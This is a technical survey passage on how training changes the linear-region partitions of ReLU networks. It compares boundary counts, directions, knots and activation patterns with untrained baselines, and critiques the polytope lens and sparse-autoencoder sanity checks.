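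An average over lines or random points is a reasonable measure of how much boundary a network has, but a weak test for learning. A better test is to compare groups of places, chosen in advance, where learning should produce different changes.

### Boundaries that hardly matter

All these statistics count a boundary in full even if the output barely changes there. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, object that many neighbouring cells in a large network compute nearly the same function, so their number is a poor guide to how complicated the function is. They propose to measure absolute deviation instead. Along a segment, draw the straight line a(x) that joins the network's outputs at the two ends, and calculate

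∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx.

This is the area between the network's output f and the straight line. It is zero if the output is affine along the whole segment, no matter how many boundaries the segment crosses.

In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between the number of cells on a path and its absolute deviation was between −0.15 and 0.27. The comparison used 1,024 closed paths, each joining slightly shifted copies of a training image. Training on partly random labels, which requires a more irregular function, raised the deviation on nearly every path in both a ResNet18 and an eight-layer VGG network. The number of cells rose on most paths in the ResNet18 but fell on practically all paths in the VGG network. As ResNet18s were made wider, the number of cells grew steadily, while the deviation peaked and then declined along with the test error.

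Training increased the number of cells on 79–100% of paths, depending on the network, dataset and labels. This fits the earlier rise in boundary density near data if training ended soon after the networks had fitted their images, although it appears to contradict the later fall.

Absolute deviation also increased with training on almost every path, but this could be solely because trained classifiers often have much larger outputs than untrained ones. Multiplying a network's last-layer weights and biases by ten multiplies the deviation by ten without moving any boundary. Dividing the deviation by the typical size of the output would remove this effect.

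The measure can also understate fine structure. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 to the middle of a segment of length 1 and then falls with slope −1. The output then has one switch and a deviation of 1/4. If it instead zigzags through ten equal teeth with the same slopes, it has 19 switches but a deviation of only 1/40. The second function is more complicated by most standards, but it stays closer to a straight line.

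Weighting each switch by the change in slope would keep the locations of the boundaries while giving little weight to those that barely affect the output. When one neuron switches, the output's slope along the segment changes by the rate at which the neuron's weighted sum is changing, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. Adding the sizes of these changes gives 2 for the single peak and 38 for the ten teeth. Exact line tracing already calculates the slopes needed. Gamba and colleagues suggest giving redundant regions less weight but leave it to future work.

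In the breast-cancer networks, training added switches between the classes and removed switches within them. A weighted count could show whether the added switches change the output more than the removed ones did. It would need the same correction for output size as absolute deviation, and it would also have to be measured on random networks. The plain count is still the right choice for finding which inputs share an activation pattern, because a neuron that switches changes the pattern even if the output stays the same.

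## Boundary directions and boundaries left over from initialization

Counting boundaries can miss changes in their directions. Random weights lead to a simple prediction about these directions, which we can check against a trained network. We can also ask which boundaries training hardly moved, since those stay random however well the network performs.

### What random weights predict about direction

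A neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary, so it gives the boundary's direction. Independent Gaussian weights make all directions equally likely. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random weight vector and any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 784 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.036, so about 95% of random weight vectors lie within about 4° of a right angle to the fixed direction.

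Each neuron's cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a layer of 256 neurons should have 128 negative cosines on average, with a standard deviation of 8. We have to choose the direction before looking at the weights, because some direction will always fit a given set of weights better than chance.

### Filter directions in image networks

An early direct test came from Gamba, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperplane Arrangements of Trained ConvNets Are Biased*. They used the all-ones direction, along which every input to a layer rises by the same amount. For a convolutional filter with weight vector w, in a layer with N inputs, the cosine is

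(sum of the filter's weights) / (‖w‖·√N).

A filter has the same weights at every position in the image, so all its neurons have the same cosine. This cosine has the same sign as the sum of the weights.

In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, about half of the filters in each layer had a negative cosine before training. During training on ImageNet, nearly all filters became negative in every layer except the first, which stayed near half. Networks that other groups had trained and released also had deeper layers in which almost all the cosines had the same sign. Random weights practically never do this. For a layer of F filters, the chance that all the signs agree is 2/2ᶠ, or about one in 10¹⁹ for 64 filters. (The paper gives F/2ᶠ, which is the chance that exactly one filter is negative.)

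The all-ones direction is meaningful in later layers because it runs through the middle of the region where every coordinate is zero or more. All the data lie in this region because the inputs to these layers are outputs of earlier ReLUs. If a filter's weights sum to a negative number, a strong enough uniform input switches the filter off at every position.

Gamba and colleagues suggest that the first layer differs because it detects edges. Dark-to-light edges are as common in photographs as light-to-dark ones, so a filter and its negative are both useful. Deeper filters respond to more abstract patterns, such as faces, and the negative of a face does not appear in photographs. In a control that supports part of this account, they trained VGG19, a network with 16 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its first layer still stayed near half, so non-negative inputs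 alone do not cause the shift.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the first layer did shift towards negative cosines. Gamba and colleagues attribute this to digits having only one kind of edge. But pixel values in this experiment ran from −1 to 1, so the digits' background, which is usually black, would be −1. A filter whose weights have a negative sum then gives a positive result on the background, so its neurons tend to be on there. In later layers, a negative sum tends to switch neurons off.

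### Features or sparser activity

A very small change in the average weight can produce the whole shift. Suppose each filter has 2,304 weights, from 3 × 3 positions in 256 channels. If training lowers every weight by 4% of the weights' standard deviation, the average sum of a filter's weights falls by about two standard deviations of that sum, and about 98% of filters end up with a negative sum. The directions could still be completely random apart from this small shift, which all the weights share.

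The same change makes the neurons much less active. The average neuron would be on for about 13% of inputs instead of 50%, according to a rough calculation that ignores biases and treats the inputs as independent ReLU outputs of Gaussian signals. This sparse activity fits the explanation in terms of features, because a filter that detects a particular feature should be off most of the time, but it can also arise without any particular feature being detected.

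A moment-matched network keeps the average of each trained weight matrix, so it would probably reproduce most of the shift. We could look for learned directions beyond this shift by subtracting each filter's average weight and comparing the remaining vectors with random ones.

Several of the controls in the study bear on what causes the shift:

- On CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, the cosines stayed balanced until the training loss began to fall, around epoch 20. Layers 2 to 5 then became more one-sided. The shift can therefore accompany the fitting of meaningless labels.
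- With correct labels but randomly shuffled pixels, the shift was weaker than with intact images, so the spatial structure of the images seems to contribute.
- When VGG19 failed to learn ImageNet, the cosines stayed balanced even in layers whose weights had changed. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from learning and not just from running the optimizer. A network whose loss never falls gets little consistent guidance, though, so this doesn't show what kind of learning matters.

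When VGG19 trained successfully on ImageNet, the cosine first became negative in almost all layers, but it ended up strongly positive in layers 2, 6 and 7. Sparser activity does not obviously explain this, because positive weight sums tend to switch neurons on. Negative biases could cancel that effect, but the cosine ignores biases. Measuring how often each neuron is on would show whether activity became sparser.

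Another test would be to train otherwise similar networks with batch normalization, which none of these networks used. Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's average weighted sum, so a common shift in the weights would no longer make neurons less active. If the directional shift disappeared, sparser activity would be the more likely explanation.

### Learning with almost the same boundaries

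A network can fit its data while its boundaries hardly move. This happens in lazy training, also called the kernel regime, where the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training depends on scale and can occur at any width. If we multiply a network's output by a large number α and make it start at zero, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output.

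Width has this effect under a common scaling, in which the output is a sum over m neurons divided by √m. If each neuron's contribution to the sum changes by about 1/√m in a useful direction, the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Before training, the neurons' weighted sums are spread over a range that does not shrink with width, so at a given input only about one neuron in √m is close enough to zero to change sign. The number of neurons that switch therefore grows like √m, while their share of the layer shrinks.

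In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) proved this for one-hidden-layer networks in which only the biases are trained. Training can shift the boundaries but not rotate them, so they keep their random initial directions. They trained such networks on 30 points in five dimensions and recorded how many neurons had switched on or off at each training input since initialization.

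| Neurons | Share switched per input | Number switched per input | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.5% | 32 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,024 | 5.6% | 57 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2.9% | 117 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16,384 | 1.4% | 231 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The widest network fits best and has the smallest share of switches. While no neuron switches, raising a neuron's bias adds a constant to the output wherever that neuron is on. Training is then ordinary linear regression with the starting activation patterns as features. At a width of 16,384, the network's predictions on new inputs differed from the regression's by 1.5% of the change that the regression made, compared with 17% at a width of 256.

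A random-looking partition is therefore not evidence that the network failed to learn. In a lazy network, the random boundaries provide a large set of features, and the network learns by slightly adjusting how it uses them.

Practical networks are usually less lazy than this. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime. They also trained a two-layer network with 100 inputs on a task that three neurons could represent, and found that it generalized worse as they increased its starting weights.

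The breast-cancer networks of Özkan and Hirsch may show some of the effect of width. If changes in activation patterns shrink like 1/√m, doubling the width m should multiply them by about 0.71. In these networks, doubling the width multiplied the rise in switches between classes by 0.73 with two layers and by 0.39 with three. The close match in the two-layer network could be luck, since the results come from a single data split and the theory covers only one hidden layer.

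### Knots on a line

Networks with one input and one hidden layer show most clearly what makes boundaries move. Each boundary is a single point, called a knot, where the slope of the function can change. Let a neuron contribute c·max{0, ax − b} to the output, so that its knot is at x = b/a. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, showed that under gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity

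c² − a² − b²

never changes. Scaling up a and b together has the same effect on the output as scaling up c, so training changes c² and a² + b² at the same rate.

This quantity largely determines whether the knot moves. The error signal turns the vector (a, b), and therefore moves the knot, at a rate proportional to c/√(a² + b²). It changes c at a rate proportional to √(a² + b²). If (a, b) has length 10 and c is 0.1, these factors are 0.01 and 10, so the output weight can change a thousand times as fast as the direction turns, and the knot stays almost where it started. With the two sizes swapped, the direction can turn a thousand times as fast as the output weight changes. The balance between layers therefore matters as well as the overall scale. *Get rich quick* (2024) varied both and tracked how far the activation patterns moved from their starting state.

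The two regimes also produce different functions. With fixed knots and uniformly distributed starting parameters, a very wide network fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Each of its many random knots changes the slope slightly, and the output weights alone determine the shape. When the knots can move, they cluster at training points, and the function is nearly straight between clusters. In experiments fitting a sine wave, Williams and colleagues moved from one result to the other by changing only the balance between c and (a, b).

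A training point attracts or repels knots when the network's error there is large and has the opposite sign from a weighted average of the errors at neighbouring points. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) adds that knots can pass smoothly over some training points, and that a point's effect can change during training. Knots therefore cluster at only some training points.

Knots can gather before the network has learned anything useful. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained networks of about 200 neurons to fit five points in a zigzag. Small starting weights usually produced a simple zigzag of straight lines, while larger ones produced irregular curves. With small starting weights, the knots moved and lined up while the loss stayed almost constant, and the loss fell only afterward. A checkpoint saved before the loss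 begins to fall may already have an organized partition, so it should not replace the true starting weights as a comparison.

Maennel and colleagues proved that, with very small starting weights and step sizes, training on a given dataset can end in only finitely many functions, however wide the network is. If K training points lie on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 knots. In *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) reached a similar result without assuming small starting weights. They studied very wide networks trained for a long time with a penalty on large weights and a little random noise. As the noise vanishes, the learned function has at most three knots between neighbouring training points.

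These knots need not lie at training points or mark any change in the target. Suppose the training points x = −10 and x = 10 both have the target value 2. A flat line would fit them, but Shevchenko and colleagues proved that the trained function must have a knot between them. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) later proved that knots can occur only at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. These positions result from the weight penalty. For example, a neuron reaches a given value at x = 10 with the smallest penalty when its weight is ten times its bias, which puts the knot at −0.1. Training moved the knot to a position determined by the penalty and the scale of the data, although the target does not change there.

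### Directions that collapse together

Liang and colleagues extend the analysis of Shevchenko and colleagues to any number of inputs. They show that each neuron's combined weight-and-bias vector either shrinks to zero or lines up with one of a limited number of directions. In a simulation with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, the vectors gathered along a few directions, so many boundaries coincided, whereas random weights would have given 1,000 different boundaries.

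The theorem limits the number of directions to 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. For M points in general position in d dimensions, P equals R(M − 1, d), the number of cells that M − 1 hyperplanes in general position form.

For ten points in a plane, P = 46, so there are at most 91 directions. For a thousand points, the limit is 999,001, which does not restrict any ordinary network. The actual number of directions can be far below the limit.

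Each surviving direction also divides the training inputs differently, counting which inputs are on the positive side, on the negative side and exactly on the boundary. In a random network, many neurons may divide the training data in the same way with slightly different boundaries, but in the trained network these boundaries merge.

To test for collapse in a trained network, we can count pairs of neurons whose weight-and-bias vectors point in nearly the same direction. When there are few inputs, this count has to be compared with the count for random vectors, because many pairs can align by chance. With two inputs, the vectors have three coordinates, and 1,000 vectors in random directions include about 2,500 pairs with a cosine above 0.99. With hundreds of inputs, even one such pair would be practically impossible by chance.

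Even a clear collapse would not show that the network learned its task. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels, so training on shuffled labels should also produce a collapse. Which directions remain may still depend on the labels, so comparing the directions from training on real and shuffled labels would be more informative than counting them.

The result also applies to an idealized network with one hidden layer, practically unlimited width and very long training. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) describes an intermediate stage with several inputs, in which a data point attracts a boundary that can still pivot around it. There is much less theory for deeper networks, and Patel and Montúfar call the movement of linear regions during training a significant open problem even for shallow ones.

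### How much has switched since the start

The simplest test for leftover boundaries is to save the starting weights, run the same inputs through the network before and after training, and count the neuron-input pairs whose on/off state has changed. Chizat and colleagues measure laziness by the share of pairs that stay unchanged, which they call the stability of activations. Two unrelated random networks differ in about half of all pairs, so a changed share of 12.5% or 1.4% means most of the starting partition remains around the data. Chaudhari and Moura found nearly the same shares on new inputs as on training inputs.

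A high share is harder to interpret. If neurons are on for 50% of inputs before training and 13% afterwards, at least 37% of pairs must have switched, even if the only change was a common shift in the weights. Reports of the share should therefore include the change in activity. In later layers, a neuron can also switch because its inputs changed while its own weights stayed the same.

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the changes at each training step. In fully connected networks, convolutional networks and the ReLU layers of transformers, changes in activation patterns subsided about three times earlier than changes in the weights. This shows when the partition around the data settles, but not how much of the initial partition survives, since many neurons could switch in the first few epochs. The networks also trained without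 learning-rate decay, so random variation between batches may have kept the weights moving after the networks had mostly stopped improving.

### Agreement between training runs

Boundaries left over from initialization depend on the starting weights, so they should differ between networks trained from different random seeds. Boundaries that the data or task requires should recur across seeds. To test this, we can match each first-layer neuron in one trained network to the neuron with the most similar direction in another and record the cosine between the two directions. The same matching on untrained networks provides a necessary baseline, because the best of many random matches is better than a typical one. With 784 inputs and 256 neurons, the best cosine averages about 0.10 by chance.

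Agreement above this level shows that training moved the boundaries towards the same places, though the inputs alone may be responsible. A lack of agreement is less informative, since two networks can learn different boundaries that work equally well. To test more directly whether boundaries are left over from initialization, we would do the reverse: train two networks from the same starting weights on different labels, and check whether they resemble each other more than networks with different starting weights do.

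Agreement in a summary statistic is weaker evidence. Gamba and colleagues found that the share of negative cosines varied little between runs in most layers, but two layers with the same share can have completely different filters.

### Resetting a layer

The switched share and the comparison of seeds measure whether boundaries moved, while resetting a layer shows whether the network needs the changes training made to that layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer of a trained network to its initial weights, left the other layers unchanged and measured the test error without retraining. They then repeated the test with fresh random weights in that layer.

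In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights badly damaged performance, while resetting any later layer did little harm. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. A later layer's initial weights are just as random as the new ones, so the rest of the network must have adapted to those particular initial weights. The trained network therefore depends on the layer's original boundaries, even though they were set without the training data.

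The weights in the later layers may still have changed during training. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and how well the network performed after that layer was reset, so a successful reset shows only that the movement was unnecessary for accuracy. A reset also does not restore the original boundaries in the network's input space, because the reset neurons use their starting weights but receive signals from earlier layers that training has changed.

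In residual networks, where each block adds its output to a copy of its input, many blocks also tolerated fresh random weights, probably because the copied signal dominates and the block contributes little. This tolerance is therefore not evidence that the network relies on the block's initial boundaries. Resetting blocks one at a time can also exaggerate how much of a network is left over from initialization. In a 152-layer residual network, these single resets raised the average error on CIFAR-10 only from 8.54% to 8.74%, but resetting all the tolerant layers together gave poor results. Resetting about half of the layers together worked much better.

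Gamba and colleagues combined resetting with their directional statistic. In VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, only the first eight convolutional layers were critical, meaning that resetting them caused a large loss of accuracy. Only layers 2 to 8 had strongly negative cosines. Resetting any single later layer had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, layers 9 and 10 also became critical and had strongly negative cosines. On ImageNet, every layer was critical.

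The directional shift can therefore suggest which layers training had to change, and measuring it requires only the weights. The first layer is a clear exception, because its cosines stayed balanced but resetting it did great damage. A layer can learn directions that the network depends on while its cosines with the all-ones direction stay balanced, so balanced cosines alone don't show that its boundaries are left over from initialization.

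## Activation patterns as carriers of meaning

Some of a trained network's boundaries may be left over from initialization, but the combination of neurons active at an input could still carry meaning. Black and colleagues based an interpretability approach, the polytope lens, on this idea. They compared some of their results with an untrained network, but not their grouping of inputs by activation pattern. The missing comparison matters because activation patterns in an untrained network also group similar inputs together.

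### The polytope lens

Interpretability researchers often look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But one neuron or direction can respond to several unrelated things. For example, Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction also leaves out the size of the activation vector (the list of a layer's outputs). When Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for an image of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, even though the direction of those activations had not changed.

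Their alternative starts from the activation pattern of the layers from some layer L onwards. This pattern identifies a cell in the input space of layer L, which is usually a space of hidden activations rather than images. Since neighbouring cells usually apply similar affine maps, the Hamming distance between two patterns (the number of neurons whose states differ) should indicate how different their maps are. On this view, the basic unit of meaning is a group of nearby cells that apply similar maps. A network that has to treat two inputs alike can send them to nearby cells.

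After Black and colleagues posted the work on a forum in September 2022, a commenter asked about layer normalization, which rescales a transformer's activation vectors before each layer processes them. The commenter argued that if rescaling can move a vector into a different cell, training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful cells. The authors agreed that this seemed reasonable but replied that a network can have both. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, each cell is a cone and so covers a range of directions. They added that the polytope lens matters only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain.

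The commenter answered that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even a randomly initialized one, so the real claim must be that polytopes make a network easier to interpret. This seems right. Nonlinearity is a reason to study cells, but because random networks are nonlinear too, it isn't evidence that the cells have learned meanings.

Black and colleagues made three predictions that go further.

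| Prediction | Main test | Result | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each | Cluster activation vectors and activation patterns | Clusters mostly had one meaning | None reported |
| Boundaries are denser between classes than within them | Compare patterns for pairs of images | Slightly denser between classes | Yes, no such difference |
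| The predicted class changes where boundaries are dense | Scale activation vectors up and down | Partly supported, with a dense shell of boundaries around the origin | Yes, no shell |

### How random patterns preserve similarity

Take a neuron with random Gaussian weights and no bias, and two inputs separated by an angle θ. Only the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane through the origin and the two inputs affects the neuron's state at either of them. In that plane, the neuron's boundary is a line through the origin, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The line separates the inputs if it falls within the angle between them, so

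probability that the neuron's states differ = θ/π,

with θ in radians. Two inputs with a cosine of 0.9 are 25.8° apart, so about 144 of 1,000 random neurons will differ between them. With a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 60° and about 333 neurons will differ. The standard deviations are only 11 and 15 neurons, so the patterns distinguish the closer pair from the more distant one almost without error.

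The affine maps are similar too. In a random network with one hidden layer, each neuron that is on adds its own random contribution to the map. Two inputs share the contributions of the neurons that are on for both, and a fraction 1 − θ/π of the neurons on for one input are also on for the other. When the input has many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two maps is close to this fraction, which is 0.86 for the closer pair and 0.67 for the other. The polytope lens's premise that similar patterns have similar maps therefore holds before any training.

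Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for deep networks in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For wide random networks with L hidden layers and no biases, the steepest slope of the output anywhere exceeds the typical slope at a fixed point by a factor of only √(1 + ln L), up to a constant. Their proof adapts methods for random hyperplanes to bound how much the slope can differ between nearby points.

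Later random layers still preserve the order of similarities, but they bring all the activation vectors closer together in direction. If two inputs to a wide random layer without biases are at an angle θ, the cosine between the layer's two outputs is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Applying this repeatedly gives the number of differing neurons in each layer. The last two columns show that number divided by the distance between the original inputs, assuming both inputs have length 1.

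| Layer of 1,000 neurons | Differ, cosine 0.9 | Differ, cosine 0.5 | Per unit distance, cosine 0.9 | Per unit distance, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 333 | 321 | 333 |
| 2 | 136 | 292 | 305 | 292 |
| 3 | 130 | 260 | 291 | 260 |

### What clusters of patterns show

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, a language model. Most clusters had a single recognizable meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. They then reduced each neuron in GPT2-small to on or off and clustered the patterns by Hamming distance. Similar examples still clustered together. In early layers, one cluster grouped "http" with "https", while clusters in later layers included synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials.

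Black and colleagues call this success "mildly surprising" because the patterns discard the sizes of the activations. The angle formula makes it less surprising, since 1,000 random on/off states are enough to estimate the angle between two vectors to within about 3°. They also expect any method that groups sufficiently nearby activations to produce clusters that each have one meaning. That expectation does not depend on training, so we cannot tell how much of the clustering comes from training without comparing against an untrained network.

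The test also does not establish the prediction. A commenter pointed out that the clusters came from whole activation vectors, so they show only that similar examples have similar representations. To show that one direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each, Black and colleagues would have to examine the examples along that direction. When they did look at individual directions, extracted from the activations by a separate method, most had a single meaning, which fits the rival view at least as well.

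Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits. They plotted the last hidden layer's activation patterns for 10,000 test images using t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The patterns formed ten clusters, one for each digit. In an untrained network, the last hidden layer's patterns showed no visible structure, but the first layer's showed some.

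The angle formula predicts the structure in the first layer. The absence of structure in the third layer is harder to explain, because random patterns there should still preserve much of the similarity between inputs. The signals may have shrunk from layer to layer until random biases determined most of the neurons' states. A t-SNE plot can also fail to show structure that a numerical test would find.

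Srivastava and colleagues tested a trained network's activation patterns by classifying each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar patterns. This made 158 errors in 10,000, compared with 161 for the network's own output. But the same method applied to raw pixels classifies about 97% of handwritten digits correctly, so patterns from a random network could also score well.

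Their result for the CIFAR-10 photographs is much better evidence of learning. Classification by pattern had an error rate of 11.4%, compared with 9.9% for the network itself. (These were maxout networks, where a pattern records which weighted sum in each group is largest.) Classification by raw pixel similarity gets most of these photographs wrong, so patterns that only preserved that similarity would do far worse. The network had learned to bring photographs of the same class together, and its patterns reflected that.

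Structure that survives training can also be mistaken for something learned. In *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, Ye (2025) calculated the map that a small network without biases applied to each of 1,000 handwritten digits, and plotted these maps before and after training. Training separated the 4s, 7s and 9s, which had been mixed together. The 0s and 6s stood somewhat apart even in the untrained network. The 1s formed separate groups both before and after training, probably for different handwriting styles. Ye suggests that the network had learned to process the styles differently, but a simpler explanation is that training did not remove a division that was already in the data.

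Clusters of similar patterns can show which inputs a network represents similarly. They show that the network learned those similarities only if they are better than clusters from an untrained network. Even then, the cells may not carry the meaning, because training may have moved the activation vectors, with the boundaries only reflecting their new positions.

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) treats each ReLU as a gate and reports experiments in which almost all of the learned information was in the gates' on/off states. It describes the active part of an untrained network as random. That is true for any single input, but the active parts for two similar inputs overlap heavily, as the angle formula shows. *The Sign Code* (2026) goes further and argues that on/off states are sufficient to carry a network's information and have the dominant causal effect when researchers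 intervene on them. Sufficiency alone would not distinguish learned patterns from random ones, because random patterns also retain much information about their inputs.

### Boundary density within and between classes

Black and colleagues tested the second prediction on a trained InceptionV1 and an untrained control. For pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the two activation patterns by the distance between the activation vectors. This approximates the boundary density, although it misses neurons that switch twice between the two images. The density was lower for same-class pairs than for different-class pairs in the trained network (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but not in the untrained one.

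The difference is small, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, and their bar chart exaggerates it because the vertical axis starts at 80%. We can estimate the difference from the test, which had about 1,873 degrees of freedom. If densities vary about equally within and between classes, it is between 0.34 and 0.68 standard deviations across pairs, so the two distributions overlap a great deal.

The test counted pairs of images, and the chart compares just one trained network with one untrained network, so the tiny p-value does not reflect variation between networks.

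Dividing by distance does not fully remove the effect of geometry either. Suppose the pair with a cosine of 0.9 in the table for random layers comes from one class, and the pair with a cosine of 0.5 comes from two. In the first layer, the density is about 4% lower within the class, which is the direction Black and colleagues predicted. Over all three layers, it is about 4% higher. Random boundaries can shift the comparison by a few percent either way, depending on how many layers the pattern covers.

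This could also contribute to their finding that the gap between classes grew in layers closer to the output. They explain this by saying that features in later layers are more informative about an image's class. But a pattern that starts near the output covers fewer layers, and in the random example, having fewer layers also shifts the comparison towards lower density within classes.

The untrained network may not have controlled for this geometry. Black and colleagues report that activations from different inputs converged on the same output in their untrained InceptionV1. If the activation vectors already pointed in nearly the same direction where the measurement began, geometry would have had almost no effect. For example, the random densities in the first layer differ by less than 0.1% between cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. The trained network's activations were presumably more spread out,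 so even random boundaries could have produced a difference between classes in that network.

A better control would keep the trained layers that produce the activations and randomize only the layers after them. The random boundaries would then act on the same activation vectors. If the difference between classes disappeared, we could attribute that difference to where training placed the boundaries.

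The switch counts in the breast-cancer networks are stronger evidence for the same prediction, because they come from 50 trained networks and are measured along segments between inputs, which training cannot move.

### The shell around the origin

To test the third prediction, Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors up and down and recorded the boundary density and the predicted class. In the examples they plotted, density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin, and they found a peak in every direction they tried. As they scaled a vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class often changed. They concluded that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.

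The untrained network had no such shell, but this does not establish that the shell was learned, because the network's biases could explain the difference. Without biases, every boundary in a layer passes through the origin of that layer's input space, so scaling an activation vector up or down never switches a neuron on or off. The layer's outputs grow or shrink in proportion, so the same holds in the next layer. A random network without biases therefore cannot have a shell, whatever its weights.

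The untrained InceptionV1 may have been such a network. Black and colleagues used a version with batch normalization, which has almost no effect in a new network in evaluation mode. The other hidden-layer biases in networks of this kind are usually absent or start at zero. If InceptionV1 was such a network, that would also explain why the predicted class stayed the same as they scaled the activations. They suspected that batch normalization might have made the outputs converge, but did not investigate.

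With calibrated batch normalization, even random weights can produce a peak. Every boundary in the first normalized layer then passes through the average activation vector h̄. As we multiply an activation vector a by a growing factor s, starting from zero, we cross boundaries most often where the scaled vector passes closest to h̄, which is at

s = (h̄·a)/‖a‖².

If h̄ accounts for half of the squared length of a, and the rest of a is at right angles to h̄, the peak is at s = 1/2, halfway to the origin. This matches the position that Black and colleagues report, and the calculation doesn't require any learning.

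The calculation does not explain everything, because a peak also appeared when random noise replaced the activation vector. If the noise were at right angles to h̄, the peak in the first layer would be at the origin. Later layers might still produce a peak farther out, and simulating a calibrated random network would show whether they do.

### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Researchers have compared trained and random networks more thoroughly with another interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express each of a model's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to describe what each one responds to.

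Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

- A moment-matched model with every weight matrix redrawn, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word).
- A moment-matched model that kept the trained embeddings.
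- The model's own starting weights.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, as a control that should score at chance.

For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models. Features from a random network can therefore be as easy to describe as learned ones.

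The moment-matched models resembled the trained model more closely than its own starting weights did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the size of the weights, and moment matching preserves that change. This is a good reason to match weight size in partition studies too.

They did find a measure that separated trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was distributed over different tokens and took the entropy of that distribution,

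H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth, which suggests that their features mostly recognized particular tokens.

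Features that are both easy to describe and spread over many tokens are better evidence of learning than features with only one of these properties. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer, and its features responded to many tokens without a describable pattern.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine when each feature activates. In the third, they let the dictionary directions change during training, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

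This third baseline nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. For one common design, tested on the Gemma-2-2B language model, its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. It also matched or beat the trained version in a test of whether researchers could edit one fact about a subject without changing others.

However, these directions were only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The baseline could therefore still learn a great deal. The fully fixed dictionary is a stricter test, and it scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, compared with about 0.72–0.74 for the trained version.

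Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs reproduced 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

### Applying these controls to partitions

The numerical results do not transfer to partitions. A sparse autoencoder fits its dictionary to each network, which may help it find describable features in a random one. Activation patterns are not fitted in this way, and the angle formula predicts how they behave in a random network. GPT2-small also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so its on/off patterns do not define exact cells, each with a single affine map.

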